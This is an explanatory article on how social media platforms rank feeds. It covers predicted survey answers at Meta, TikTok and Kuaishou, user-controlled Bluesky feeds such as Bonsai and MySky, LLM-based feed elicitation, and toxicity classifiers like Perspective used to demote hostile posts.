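The researchers who rebuilt Twitter feeds from people's answers had a rating for every post they could choose from, but a platform has almost no ratings. On Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, a one-question survey appears with about 0.5% of video views, and people click on fewer than 2% of those surveys (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*). That is fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. The Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that asking much more often would risk annoying users.

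Platforms therefore train a model on the survey answers they have and use it to predict the missing ones, much as they predict likes. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up already used item-level surveys.

### From a few answers to a prediction for every video

A platform first chooses which video views to ask about. If it chooses at random, people who scroll past a video are as likely to get the question as people who finish it. This gives surveys an advantage over likes, most of which come from a small fraction of users. Kuaishou's selection isn't fully random because the app waits until someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so the answers provide little information about videos that people skip at once.

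The survey question has to be short. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and lets people answer "uncertain". *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes two TikTok surveys, one on whether people liked a video and another on whether it is suitable for the app. People who consider a video unsuitable can give a reason, for example that it is hateful, sexually suggestive or uninteresting, which the platform can't learn from a skip.

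The next step is to correct for who answers. Suppose a platform asks 10,000 keen survey-takers and 10,000 reluctant ones about the same video. Of the keen users, 4% answer, and 80% of those say they liked it. Of the reluctant users, 1% answer, and 40% of those say they liked it. The platform gets 500 answers, of which 72% are favourable. But each group makes up half of the audience, so 60% is a better estimate. The platform can get this estimate by inverse propensity weighting, which here means counting each keen user's answer 25 times and each reluctant user's answer 100 times.

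Nobody knows a user's chance of answering a survey, so TikTok trained a second model to estimate it, partly from how many surveys the person had answered before. Weights based on these estimates helped most with the quarter of users least likely to answer. Given one video that a viewer in this group disliked and one that a viewer didn't, the model predicting dislikes picked out the disliked one 86% of the time, up from 71% without the weights. These figures come only from users who did answer, and weighting can't show what people who never answer think.

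Finally, the platform trains a model on the weighted answers and adds its predictions to the score:

score = engagement terms + w × p(survey answer)

TikTok mainly predicts unfavourable answers, such as "I don't like it", so *w* would presumably be negative.

### Meta's question about coming back

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe each of these steps at Meta. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they asked people in 18 countries how likely they were to return to the app "to view more posts like this". The question appeared straight after a video, with five answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and 63,708 people responded. The researchers weighted the responses by age, region, activity and time on the platform.

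Other users got a more familiar question, either whether the video was worth their time or how well it matched their interests. Bakhshi and colleagues then tested which answers helped predict whether a person would return to watch videos the next day. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

| Information used | All users | Users with little recorded history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, content and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
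| Plus likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus match with interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

It isn't very surprising that people who say they will come back tend to do so. The result is useful to Meta, but the question is close to a business goal. Someone who opens the app compulsively could truthfully answer "very likely" and still wish they wouldn't come back. The "worth your time" question seems closer to what the reflective self cares about in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, but its answers added nothing to the prediction. A company that picks its survey question by how well the answers predict retention will tend to pick one about retention.

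When the researchers averaged people's answers within each type of content, likelihood of returning and "worth your time" had a correlation of 0.63. The correlation was higher for videos about learning, motivation and do-it-yourself (0.69) than for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion (0.51).

To rank videos, Meta had to predict how people it hadn't surveyed would answer. Bakhshi and colleagues counted "likely" and "very likely" as a yes and the two "unlikely" answers as a no. They dropped neutral answers because including them made the predictions worse. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability.

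Those inputs include the platform's existing predictions of likes and other actions. The model might learn, for example, that a predicted share deserves more weight than a predicted long view. So the survey partly changes how Meta interprets engagement signals. The improvement from 78% to 83% came from people's actual answers. The ranking system has to predict those answers for nearly every video, so the benefit there is probably smaller.

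### How much the prediction moves a post

Meta adds the prediction to the ranking score only when it is fairly high or fairly low. If *p* is the predicted probability of a yes:

boost = α, if p is above 0.76

demotion = −β × (0.38 − p), if p is below 0.38

Meta can adjust both α and β, where β is between 0 and 1. A video between the two thresholds keeps its original score.

In the invented feed, the insulting political post, A, ranks first with a score of 0.45. Suppose the model predicts a 0.30 chance that the user would say yes to it. That is 0.08 below the threshold, so the post's score falls by at most 0.08, to 0.37, and it still ranks above the friend's photo, which has 0.35. Even with β close to 1, the prediction would have to fall below 0.28 before the photo ranked first.

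A boost could do more, putting the photo first if its predicted chance of a yes were above 0.76 and α were greater than 0.10. The woodworking video, with a score of 0.11, would need an α greater than 0.26 to pass the demoted insult. It might not qualify for a boost anyway, because the user has never opened anything on the topic, so the model has little evidence for a confident prediction.

Bakhshi and colleagues give no values for α and β, so this example shows how the formula works but not how strongly Meta applies it. They do have a reason to demote gently, because a severe penalty would bury many videos that people wanted. Leaving neutral answers aside, about 80% of predictions above the upper threshold are right, but the target for predictions below the lower threshold was only 60%.

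Meta tested the adjusted ranking against its usual one for 14 days.

| Measure | Change | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 | ±1.3 |
| Reported content | −1.36 | ±0.11 |
| How often people skip videos | −0.188 | ±0.085 |
| How often people like videos | +0.169 | ±0.100 |
| Communication with other users | +0.052 | ±0.039 |
| Sessions per user | +0.030 | ±0.026 |

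The reported changes are labelled as percentages in the paper's column heading but as percentage points in the caption and text. Percentages seem more likely, since sessions per user is a count and can't change by percentage points. On that reading, people opened the app three more times per 10,000 sessions, while "not interested" feedback fell by about 2.5%. The survey term had a much clearer effect on complaints than on returning to the app, which the question was about.

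Meta's claims became more modest between versions. The abstract of the preprint, *Retentive Relevance* (2025), reported "substantial improvements" in engagement and retention. The published abstract drops "substantial" and mentions the 14 days, and Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish longer-run value for users. Moehring and colleagues want holdouts of at least 12 months. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos took months to produce benefits, which is a good reason to wait longer than two weeks.

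### Results from Reels, TikTok and Kuaishou

Facebook has a similar model for its short videos, Reels. Meta described the model on its engineering blog in January 2026. It is based on a survey in which Meta asks viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Meta had previously used rules of thumb to guess people's interests. Of the videos these rules marked as a match, viewers agreed on only 48.3%. With the survey model, they agreed on 63.2%. The model also found 66.1% of the videos that did match, compared with 45.4% for the rules.

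As with Retentive Relevance, the model takes the main system's engagement predictions as inputs and gives videos a modest boost or a demotion. Meta also uses it earlier, to select candidate videos. This could matter more for niche interests, because changing the final score can't help a video that was never a candidate.

Kuaishou goes further and trains its main ranking model on survey answers. There are thousands of views and likes for each answer, so the answers would have little effect if the company mixed them into the usual training data. Li and colleagues therefore give the answers their own small set of parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and keep the behavioural data from changing them. An extra training step then adjusts the main model to score a video that satisfied a user higher than one that didn't. The app ranks videos using only the main model's score, with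 no separate survey term.

The companies report the following changes compared with their usual ranking.

| App | Survey answers | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2%, rule violations −0.34% |
| TikTok | "Inappropriate" answers −2.06% | Reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57% |
| Kuaishou, first of two settings | "Satisfied" +0.93%, "dissatisfied" −0.65% | Watch time +0.56%, seven-day retention measure +0.04% |

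A platform that trains a model to predict survey answers should at least expect those answers to improve. The fall in reports and dislikes on TikTok is more informative because people make those complaints without being asked. The effect on retention was again tiny, with long-term retention rising by 0.01% when Yu and colleagues improved the structure of their survey model.

The Reels figures are much larger than those for Retentive Relevance. They come from tests with more than 10 million users, but Meta's post doesn't define "total user engagement" or give the length of the tests, so the two sets of figures are hard to compare. On Kuaishou, watch time and satisfaction rose together over seven days. Li and colleagues interpret this as sustained value for users, but a week is too short to establish that. Some of the extra viewing could also be the kind that Kleinberg and colleagues call moreish.

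These companies were all testing their own products. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a more independent effort, in which academics and nonprofits worked with Meta employees to change Facebook's ranking for volunteers. The feed was meant to respond to each volunteer's feedback over several months. The team doesn't seem to have published any results yet.

### Where survey answers mislead

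Small changes in a question can change the answers considerably. Workshop participants had often found large differences between asking people whether a post made them angry and whether it would make other people angry. "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" also produced different answers.

Choosing the wording of a survey question gives a platform some freedom to choose the result it wants. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. The resulting ranking may well be better, but it is slightly misleading to say that users asked for it.

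Answers also bunch at the top of the scale, and several participants had trouble getting anything other than a 4 or 5 out of 5. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and in practice it doesn't separate videos that were somewhat worth watching from those that were very much so. YouTube has responded with a scale made up mostly of positive options: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Some people may also tap an answer at random to get rid of the question, a problem that Yu and colleagues say they haven't solved.

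It is also unclear how to tell a good survey from a bad one. Li and colleagues defend theirs by showing that satisfied viewers like and watch more than usual. Bakhshi and colleagues argue partly that their survey adds something new because its answers have little to do with engagement signals. Both arguments have some force, but a survey would be useless if its answers perfectly matched behaviour, and answers unrelated to behaviour could just be noise. It is better to check the answers against a separate outcome, such as whether people return or complain.

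Predictions of survey answers are weak even when the answers themselves are good. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, only about 56% of the posts in the top half by prediction would also be in the top half by actual answers, compared with 50% by chance. The same model can also predict answers well for cat videos and badly for politics.

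Weak predictions can still improve a feed because a platform has many posts to choose from. If predicted and actual ratings have a correlation of 0.2, the tenth of posts with the highest predictions would have actual ratings about 0.35 standard deviations above average. A platform that only adds a small adjustment to an engagement score would gain less. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The evidence on retention was more mixed. Several platforms had at least one survey model whose predictions correlated with long-term retention, but other surveys failed, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence in 2024.

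Even a perfect prediction would cover only one video at a time. Someone might consider each of 40 videos worth watching and still regret spending two hours on them. Bakhshi and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest asking people about whole sessions.

### Weighting actions by what they reveal

A predicted survey answer may be a better guide to value than a predicted like, but it is usually less precise. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) works out how to balance value against precision. It calls an action value-faithful if a user is much more likely to take it on a better item than on a worse one. Liking a video is more value-faithful than clicking on it, for example, because people click on good and bad videos alike but mostly press "like" on the good ones.

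A platform wants the better item to get the higher score as often as possible. Giving an action more weight widens the expected gap between the two scores, but it also adds the errors in predicting that action. If those errors are independent, the best weight is proportional to:

value-faithfulness ÷ variance of the prediction

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it grows quickly as predictions become less precise. If a predicted survey answer is twice as value-faithful as a predicted like but has four times the variance, it should get half the weight. This could justify a small survey term even for a platform that cares only about its users. The calculation would be more complicated for Meta's models, because they use engagement predictions as inputs and will share some of those predictions' errors.

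The theory also covers creators who try to provoke whichever actions earn a high score. In the model, competing creators put in equal effort, so the ranking stays the same and they waste their time. Creators are therefore better off if the platform favours actions that are hard to manipulate. But the model assumes that their efforts don't change the quality of the content, which is doubtful for posts written to start arguments. According to leaked Facebook research, political parties in the EU felt that a change to the ranking had forced them to be more negative.

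Milli, Pierson and Garg tested their formula on links that people shared on Facebook in 2017. Users could react to a post with like, love, haha, wow, sorry or anger. They treated "love" as a sure sign of value and judged the other five reactions by how closely they correlated with it. Each month they calculated new weights and used them to rank the next month's most-viewed links.

The researchers compared the resulting list with one that used weights based on value-faithfulness alone and another that used Facebook's weights at the time, which counted every emoji reaction, including anger, as five likes. The new weights gave users more value, as the researchers defined it, than either alternative. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality websites, though the weights weren't chosen for either result.

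The gain in value assumes that "love" means value, but people may love a comforting falsehood. The gains in accuracy and website quality don't depend on this assumption, so they are more convincing. However, the study only reranked old data, and nobody saw the new lists. A platform could use survey answers in place of "love" and test the weights on real users.

### Inferring value from return visits

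Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as either opening the app or not. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) looks instead at how often people return and when. It calls impulsive decisions "System 1" and reflective ones "System 2", and suggests that the two affect return visits differently.

Suppose a person watches celebrity gossip, comes back twice that evening and then loses interest. After a good cooking lesson, the same person returns a little more often for weeks. In the model, each session raises the chance of another visit in two ways:

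rate of visits = base rate + impulsive effect (fades fast) + value effect (fades slowly)

The size of each effect depends on what the person saw. Given enough visits, the model can estimate which content produces the lasting effect and rank items by that effect alone. The ranking then doesn't use likes and watch time directly, although they may help to describe the items.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that the effects of impulse and value can be separated under certain conditions, and tested their method on simulated users. The method identified the most valuable items almost perfectly. Ranking by the two effects combined, a stand-in for engagement, gave about half as much value, even when impulse and value conflicted only slightly. But the simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes, so the test confirms that the method works if the theory is right but doesn't show that real people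 behave this way.

It also takes a lot of data. One experiment used more than a million sessions from a single simulated user, which would take a real person about 280 years at ten visits a day. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a platform could pool data from people with similar habits. They assume that the timing of a user's earlier visits doesn't affect what the user sees, but real feeds change in response to each visit.

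The method fails when the effect of impulse lasts as long as the effect of value, because the two then look the same in the data. Someone with a compulsive habit may keep coming back for months, and the system could easily count that as satisfaction. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction out of their model for now.

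## Can people tell a feed what they want from it?

A survey answer about one video helps a platform guess what a person wants, whereas a user control lets the person change the feed by adjusting a setting or writing an instruction. Following an account is the most widely used control. Others include "show less" buttons, muted words, topic choices and sliders. More recently, language models have let people describe the feed they want in ordinary sentences.

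These controls differ in how much they let people explain their reasons. Tapping "show less" on a friend's post about football doesn't indicate whether the problem is football, the friend or the tone. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) had ten people compare several kinds of control on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. Seven participants saw the system infer the wrong reason for their reaction to a post.

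Muting a word gives a feed a reason to hide a post, but the reason is only that the post contains that word. One Bluesky user in another study had muted 30 keywords and still saw political posts. The user wanted to see researchers' posts about research but not their posts about politics, a preference that is much easier to express in a sentence than as a list of words.

### From a sentence to a ranked list

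That user was testing Bonsai, which El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) built to turn written instructions into a Bluesky feed. Suppose someone types, "I want woodworking and my friends' photos, but no political insults." Bonsai processes this request in four stages.

- **Planning.** A language model, GPT-4o, picks five to eight search words and looks for matches among about 1,800 existing feeds and lists of accounts. It suggests sources and some rules, such as "strongly prefer woodworking" and "never show political insults". The user can edit all of them.
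- **Sourcing.** Bonsai collects up to 100 posts from each source, going back 96 hours. After that it checks for new posts every 30 minutes.
- **Scoring.** The language model compares each post with the rules and gives it a relevance score from 0 to 10. Strongly preferred posts get 8 to 10, preferred ones 5 to 7, and posts that no rule covers 3 or 4. A post that the user never wants to see gets 0, and Bonsai removes it.
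- **Ranking.** Bonsai orders the remaining posts by relevance, by recency and by popularity. It then averages each post's three positions, using weights that the user sets by choosing one of four presets, and puts the post with the lowest average first.

Popularity comes from a fixed formula:

popularity = likes + 3 × reposts + 2 × replies

In the hypothetical feed, the insulting political post would score 0 and disappear. Suppose the friend's photo and the woodworking video are then ranked against a popular news story that no rule covers.

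| Post | Relevance position | Recency position | Popularity position | Average, equal weights | Average, 80% on relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodworking video | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Friend's photo | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| News story | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

With equal weights, the video ranks last even though it matches the request best. It ranks first only if relevance gets more than 60% of the weight, assuming recency and popularity split the rest equally. The preset weights therefore affect the ranking about as much as the instruction does.

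Bonsai doesn't predict what an individual user will do. It still counts everyone's likes, reposts and replies, and some of its sources may be feeds that rank by engagement. But the user's own likes no longer change the feed. One participant was relieved to be able to like a post without being shown more like it. Another wanted the feed to learn from their behaviour, and complained of wanting both control and the freedom to be lazy.

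### What 15 people did with it

El Malki and colleagues gave Bonsai to 15 Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, for a median of 11 days. The users built 36 feeds. When other people checked posts from 14 of these feeds against the written instructions, they judged 70% of the posts relevant. About 7% were posts that the instructions should have kept out.

Four participants put a good deal of work into their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five were satisfied with their first attempt and hardly changed it. The other six were disappointed by their first feed and either built a different one or gave up. One of these six had asked for posts from people nearby, but Bonsai had no location data.

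The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that people were better off with Bonsai than with their usual feeds, but the method worked well enough that some people wanted to keep it. Participants who had used older feed-building tools were especially pleased, because those tools had required them to write rules about combinations of words.

Cost and speed are more serious obstacles for a large platform. Having a large language model read all of X's candidate posts each time someone opened the For You feed would be slow and expensive. El Malki and colleagues suggest using the language model to work out a person's goals and leaving most of the ranking to cheaper models.

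### MySky: sliders on top of engagement

MySky is a Bluesky feed run by researchers at UC Berkeley and Georgetown University. It relies on sliders instead of written requests, and its settings panel follows the order in which a recommender works. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, show a panel with these settings:

| Stage | What the user can change | Setting shown |
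|---|---|---|
| Sources | How far back to look | 7 days |
| Sources | Posts from followed accounts | 30% |
| Sources | Posts that followed accounts liked | 20% |
| Sources | Authors and topics the user has liked | 25% |
| Sources | Popular posts from across the network | 25% |
| Ranking | Weight on engagement | 0.50 |
| Ranking | Weight on constructiveness | 0.50 |
| Ranking | Political posts | 1.0 (default) |
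| Final adjustments | Penalties for repeated authors and topics | – |

The four source percentages add up to 100, so raising one lowers the others.

MySky still uses a lot of engagement signals. Three of its four sources depend on likes or popularity, and half of the ranking weight in this panel goes to the predicted chance that the user will like, share or comment on a post. MySky's new element is a quality signal called the constructiveness score. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026), reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect raise the score, while generalisation, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity lower it. The score builds on classifiers from Google's Perspective API, a service that rates text. An angry post can still count as constructive if it helps people understand a disagreement.

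In the invented feed, the insult has an engagement score of 0.45, the photo 0.35 and the woodworking video 0.11. Suppose their constructiveness scores are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the feed takes a weighted average of each item's two scores.

| Weight on engagement | Insult | Photo | Woodworking video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.38 | **0.41** |
| 65% | 0.33 | **0.37** | 0.32 |
| 80% | **0.38** | 0.36 | 0.23 |

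Each post ranks first at one of the three settings. A quality signal with half the weight can change the ranking far more than the small survey adjustments Meta adds to its scores. Errors in the signal also affect the ranking more, so users depend heavily on the researchers' idea of what is constructive.

In *GreenEarth is now MySky*, Stray (2026) reported more than 60,000 daily active users on 28 August. Bluesky had about a million daily active users in April, according to Willison (2026), so MySky may reach around 6% of them. That is a lot for a research project, though the count includes people who never move a slider. Stray, who leads the project, describes the code as open source in *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms* (2026) and invites readers to "steal this algorithm".

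### Letting someone else build the feed

Bluesky users can also choose a feed that someone else has made. When a user opens one of these custom feeds, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the feed's server, which returns a ranked list of posts. *Paper Skygest* (2026) explains that Bluesky puts no limits on what the list contains. The Paper Skygest feed shows posts about academic papers from accounts the user follows, ranked newest first rather than by engagement.

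Researchers had long proposed such an arrangement under the name "middleware", in which independent providers would compete to rank a platform's posts and users would choose among them. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, studied 88,302 custom feeds and interviewed 24 people who make them. Most of the feeds had almost no audience. The study counted likes for a feed as subscriptions because Bluesky doesn't publish who views it. By that measure, about 44% had no subscribers, the median among the rest was three, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000.

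Most of the feeds in the interviews simply collect posts that contain certain keywords. Their makers are unpaid hobbyists who get little feedback and can't see the detailed data on user behaviour that Bluesky has. Some didn't fully understand the matching rules they had set up, and avoided changing them.

For You, the custom feed with the most likes on Bluesky, finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows what else they have liked recently, according to For You's *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky*. One person runs it from a gaming PC at home for about $30 a month. So even when people could pick any ranking they wanted, the feed with the most likes was based on engagement signals.

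This is a problem for anyone who expects user choice to lead people away from engagement-based ranking altogether. But For You relies on likes, and Epstein and colleagues found that likes on X matched people's stated values much better than replies did. People may be happy with a feed that makes predictions from their behaviour if it uses behaviour they endorse.

### Why most people leave the settings alone

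On most platforms, no more than a few percent of users use any ranking control other than following, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that 1% to 10% of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed.

The best-known figures come from a 2021 internal Meta document that was later made public in a court case. It reported that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when Meta hid them by default.

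If 35% left the counts hidden, the other 65% must have turned them back on, so most people could find and use the control when they disliked the default. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, the default decided the outcome for about a third of people, who may not have cared much either way. The control was a single switch that changed how posts looked. Describing an ideal feed takes far more effort, and the effects of a ranking setting are harder to notice.

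Offering good settings doesn't excuse a platform for a bad default. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that a recent settlement between Meta and US states includes the option of a chronological feed for teenagers. Few are likely to choose it unprompted, since young users rarely change their settings, according to Meta's own documents from 2022. Some said that trying to change their notification settings was overwhelming.

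Better timing can get more people to use a feed's controls. Platforms have tried introducing controls at sign-up, asking about them at certain points in a session, and putting a button on every post. One platform increased use by up to ten times with such methods. But if 1% of people used the control before, a tenfold increase would still leave 90% not using it.

The few people who use controls can improve the feed for everyone else. On Facebook in 2022, people gave negative feedback only about 0.5% as often as positive reactions, but Facebook still trained a model to predict dislikes from signals such as taps on the "X" in the corner of a post. Adding its predictions to the ranking raised "worth your time" survey results by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. Used this way, the control works like a survey, but people can abuse it by reporting or hiding posts they want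 to keep others from seeing. Some platforms limit how much such feedback counts or give more weight to users with a good record.

More people might tell a feed what they want if they could write a sentence to a language model instead of going through a page of settings. Staff at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up saw this possibility but doubted that people who won't tap a button would write full sentences.

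In 2025, Threads and Instagram announced finer control over the topics in people's feeds, and Elon Musk promised that by December X users would be able to adjust theirs "just by asking Grok". El Malki and colleagues warn that such features could become "user agency theatre", in which a company points to controls that hardly anyone uses while its ranking stays much the same.

Bluesky has its own app, Attie, for building feeds from typed requests. *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds* describes it as a way to let people who don't code build feeds. Zhou and colleagues note that in September 2026 Bluesky's AI feed builder was still in testing and wasn't part of the main app.

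### Are people's wishes too vague to rank by?

People often start with a request like "funny posts" or "important news", which leaves nearly everything about the feed unspecified. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an interview could supply the missing detail. They asked 400 people to describe a feed. Half then answered a language model's questions about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it and what tone they liked. The others got written advice on what to consider and rewrote their descriptions alone. Each person then compared two feeds of real Bluesky posts, one based on their first description and one on their second.

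| | After an interview | After written advice |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the new feed | 48% | 33% |
| No preference | 23% | 37% |
| Preferred the feed from their first description | 29% | 28% |

The written advice made little difference, so the interviewer's questions seem to have helped. One person had asked for sports news and got mostly soccer. The interviewer asked which leagues mattered, and the second feed covered American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts instead. Overall, people liked 56% of posts in the interview feeds and 50% in the feeds built from their first descriptions.

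This is a modest gain, and nearly three in ten people still preferred their original feed. Some found the new feed repetitive. Others had set so many conditions that few posts met them all, so the system added irrelevant ones. One Star Wars fan saw fewer Star Wars posts after the interview than before. The system had only 10,000 to 20,000 posts to choose from, so a larger pool would probably help. But participants may have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had put more work into it.

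During the interview, participants often repeated the model's suggestions, sometimes by copying and pasting them. Popowski and colleagues accept that people partly form their preferences during such a conversation, which gives whoever designs the questions some influence over the answers.

People may be unable to put some of what they want into words. A Bonsai participant found it hard to describe their own sense of humour, and others wanted to point to examples of posts they liked. The developer Adam Wiggins built a Bluesky feed that works roughly this way. It learned from 353 posts Wiggins had interacted with and 624 that Wiggins had probably seen and passed over.

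### Do stated goals go out of date?

Less is known about whether written goals keep working over time. Popowski and colleagues measured satisfaction in a single session, and no one in the Bonsai study used it for more than 25 days. Goyal and colleagues describe a problem they call preference debt. People tap quick reactions while reading, the system stores each one as a rule, and the rules pile up until their combined effect no longer matches what the person wants and someone has to clean them up.

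The system shows people the stored rules and lets them edit or undo them. Participants tended to react to posts as they read and to open the list of rules later, when something looked wrong. More controls didn't necessarily feel like more work if people could see what a change had done and fix it. The study was small and its participants had agreed to try the controls, so it doesn't show that ordinary users would maintain their rules.

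Follow lists can also go out of date, because a chronological feed keeps showing accounts that someone followed long ago, even if their interest has faded. A system could use behaviour to detect this and get the user's approval before changing anything. The feed would still follow the user's stated goal, but the system would again be using engagement signals.

### Would people ask for feeds that flatter their views?

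Some people would ask for a feed that favors one political side. One Bonsai participant asked for trustworthy and neutral sources, added that "a bit of liberal bias is ok", and ruled out conservative outlets. Milli and colleagues rebuilt Twitter users' feeds from their answers about what they wanted to see. These feeds were less angry and hostile than the engagement-based ones, but they also had fewer posts from the users' political opponents.

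People can feel uneasy about writing down what they want from a feed. One Bonsai participant said their behaviour was always creating an echo chamber anyway, but that "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules". That discomfort might keep some people from asking for an echo chamber, but it could equally discourage them from writing requests at all.

Many of the requests in the study had little to do with flattery, such as those for less politics of any kind, less outrage or fewer posts about the United States. Other people wanted more variety, and one was pleased to see articles from newspapers they didn't usually follow. People who avoid politics may miss news they need, but that is a different problem from seeing only one side.

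Designers can also make it harder for users to build one-sided feeds. Bonsai instructs its language model to include neutral posts that match no preference, partly to prevent echo chambers. MySky's constructiveness score depends on how people argue, whichever side they take. Both choices limit the user's control, and a determined partisan could get around them by excluding sources or following only allies.

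Researchers don't yet know whether written requests make feeds more one-sided than engagement ranking does. Neither El Malki and colleagues nor Popowski and colleagues compared the political mix of people's custom feeds with that of their usual feeds.

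## How does a feed push toxic posts down?

Some of the people who wrote instructions for their own Bluesky feeds asked for less outrage. A platform can also demote hostile posts for everyone, including the many users who never change their settings. To do this, it needs a toxicity score, which is a classifier's estimate of how likely readers are to find a text rude, hostile or disrespectful. The platform can include this score in the ranking score, like any other quality signal, without changing the engagement predictions.

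### From labelled comments to a score

Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has been the standard toxicity classifier for most of the time since it launched in 2017. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it.

Training a classifier like this starts with annotators, who read a large number of comments and mark the ones they find toxic. If six out of ten annotators object to a comment, its label might be 0.6. A model learns to predict the labels from the words and can then score posts no annotator has read. Training takes a lot of text. One public competition used about 2 million comments from a platform called Civil Comments, according to Jigsaw's *Research*.

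Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Its instructions to annotators were looser and let them mark a comment as toxic for its rudeness alone or its likely effect alone. A rude joke that kept everyone talking could therefore count as toxic. The idea that toxicity drives people away is also doubtful, since people in one experiment spent less time on social media when researchers hid toxic posts from them.

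Hartmann and colleagues warn that Perspective's scores don't correspond to agreement among annotators, so a score of 0.60 doesn't mean that 60% of readers will object. The scores are also based on the assumption that half of all texts are toxic, which is true of few feeds. On Bluesky around the 2024 US election, 6% of posts were toxic, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). If a score of 0.60 means a 60% chance of toxicity in an even mix, it means only about a 9% chance in a feed like Bluesky's, and a score of 0.90 means about 36%. This adjustment doesn't change which posts look worst, but it matters a good deal when a platform chooses a cutoff.

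### Hiding, penalising and ignoring replies

Suppose post A, the insulting political post in the invented feed, has a toxicity score of 0.60, and the friend's photo and the woodworking video have scores of 0.01 each. A fourth post, D, politely explains a local tax vote and also has a toxicity score of 0.01. It has a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.04 chance of a reply, so its ranking score is 0.30.

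The platform could hide every post with a toxicity score above 0.5, or subtract half of each post's toxicity score from its ranking score. It could also stop counting predicted replies on political posts, which doesn't require toxicity scores.

| Post | Original score | Hide above 0.5 | Subtract 0.5 × toxicity | Ignore replies on politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: insulting political post | 0.45 | hidden | 0.15 | 0.05 |
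| B: friend's photo | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.345 | 0.35 |
| C: woodworking video | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.105 | 0.11 |
| D: polite political post | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.295 | 0.10 |

The photo comes first under all three rules, but the rules treat the other posts quite differently.

Hiding posts is simple, but the result depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.7, the insult would stay in first place with its full score. Two posts with toxicity scores of 0.49 and 0.51 may be equally unpleasant, but a cutoff of 0.5 hides only the second.

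A penalty avoids this cliff. The insult leads the photo by 0.10 and its toxicity is 0.59 higher, so it loses first place once the penalty weight passes 0.10 ÷ 0.59, or about 0.17. It falls below the woodworking video at a weight of about 0.58. But when the penalty is subtracted, enough engagement can offset any amount of toxicity. If the insult had been likely to draw even more replies and had started at 0.80, it would have scored 0.50 after the penalty and still ranked first. Multiplying each score by (1 − toxicity) would handle this case better, reducing the insult to 0.32 and leaving the photo ahead at about 0.35.

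Demoting a post by even a few places can make people less likely to choose it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's page of popular posts, with the same posts in different positions, and asked which they would like to read. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place lowered its odds of being chosen by about 40%. Few participants thought position had influenced them.

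A platform can ignore replies when it ranks posts on a given topic, as Facebook did in 2021 with predicted comments and shares on civic posts. This requires a way to recognise the topic, but no toxicity classifier. Polite posts on the topic also lose the ranking credit for their replies, so in the example, the explanation of the tax vote falls below the woodworking video.

Facebook went on to demote news and politics more broadly. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, found that reactions to posts from 40 news organisations fell by 78%. The 2021 change alone can't explain this, and reactions aren't the same as views, but a fall of that size must have affected a lot of ordinary reporting.

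Instagram has had similar complaints. According to Fortune (2024), a co-founder of the account @Feminist said a typical post reached about 1 million people, while posts about abortion reached about 300,000. These are the account's own figures, from a survey for which only left-leaning accounts volunteered. They still illustrate the objection that people may need to hear about a topic that a feed demotes.

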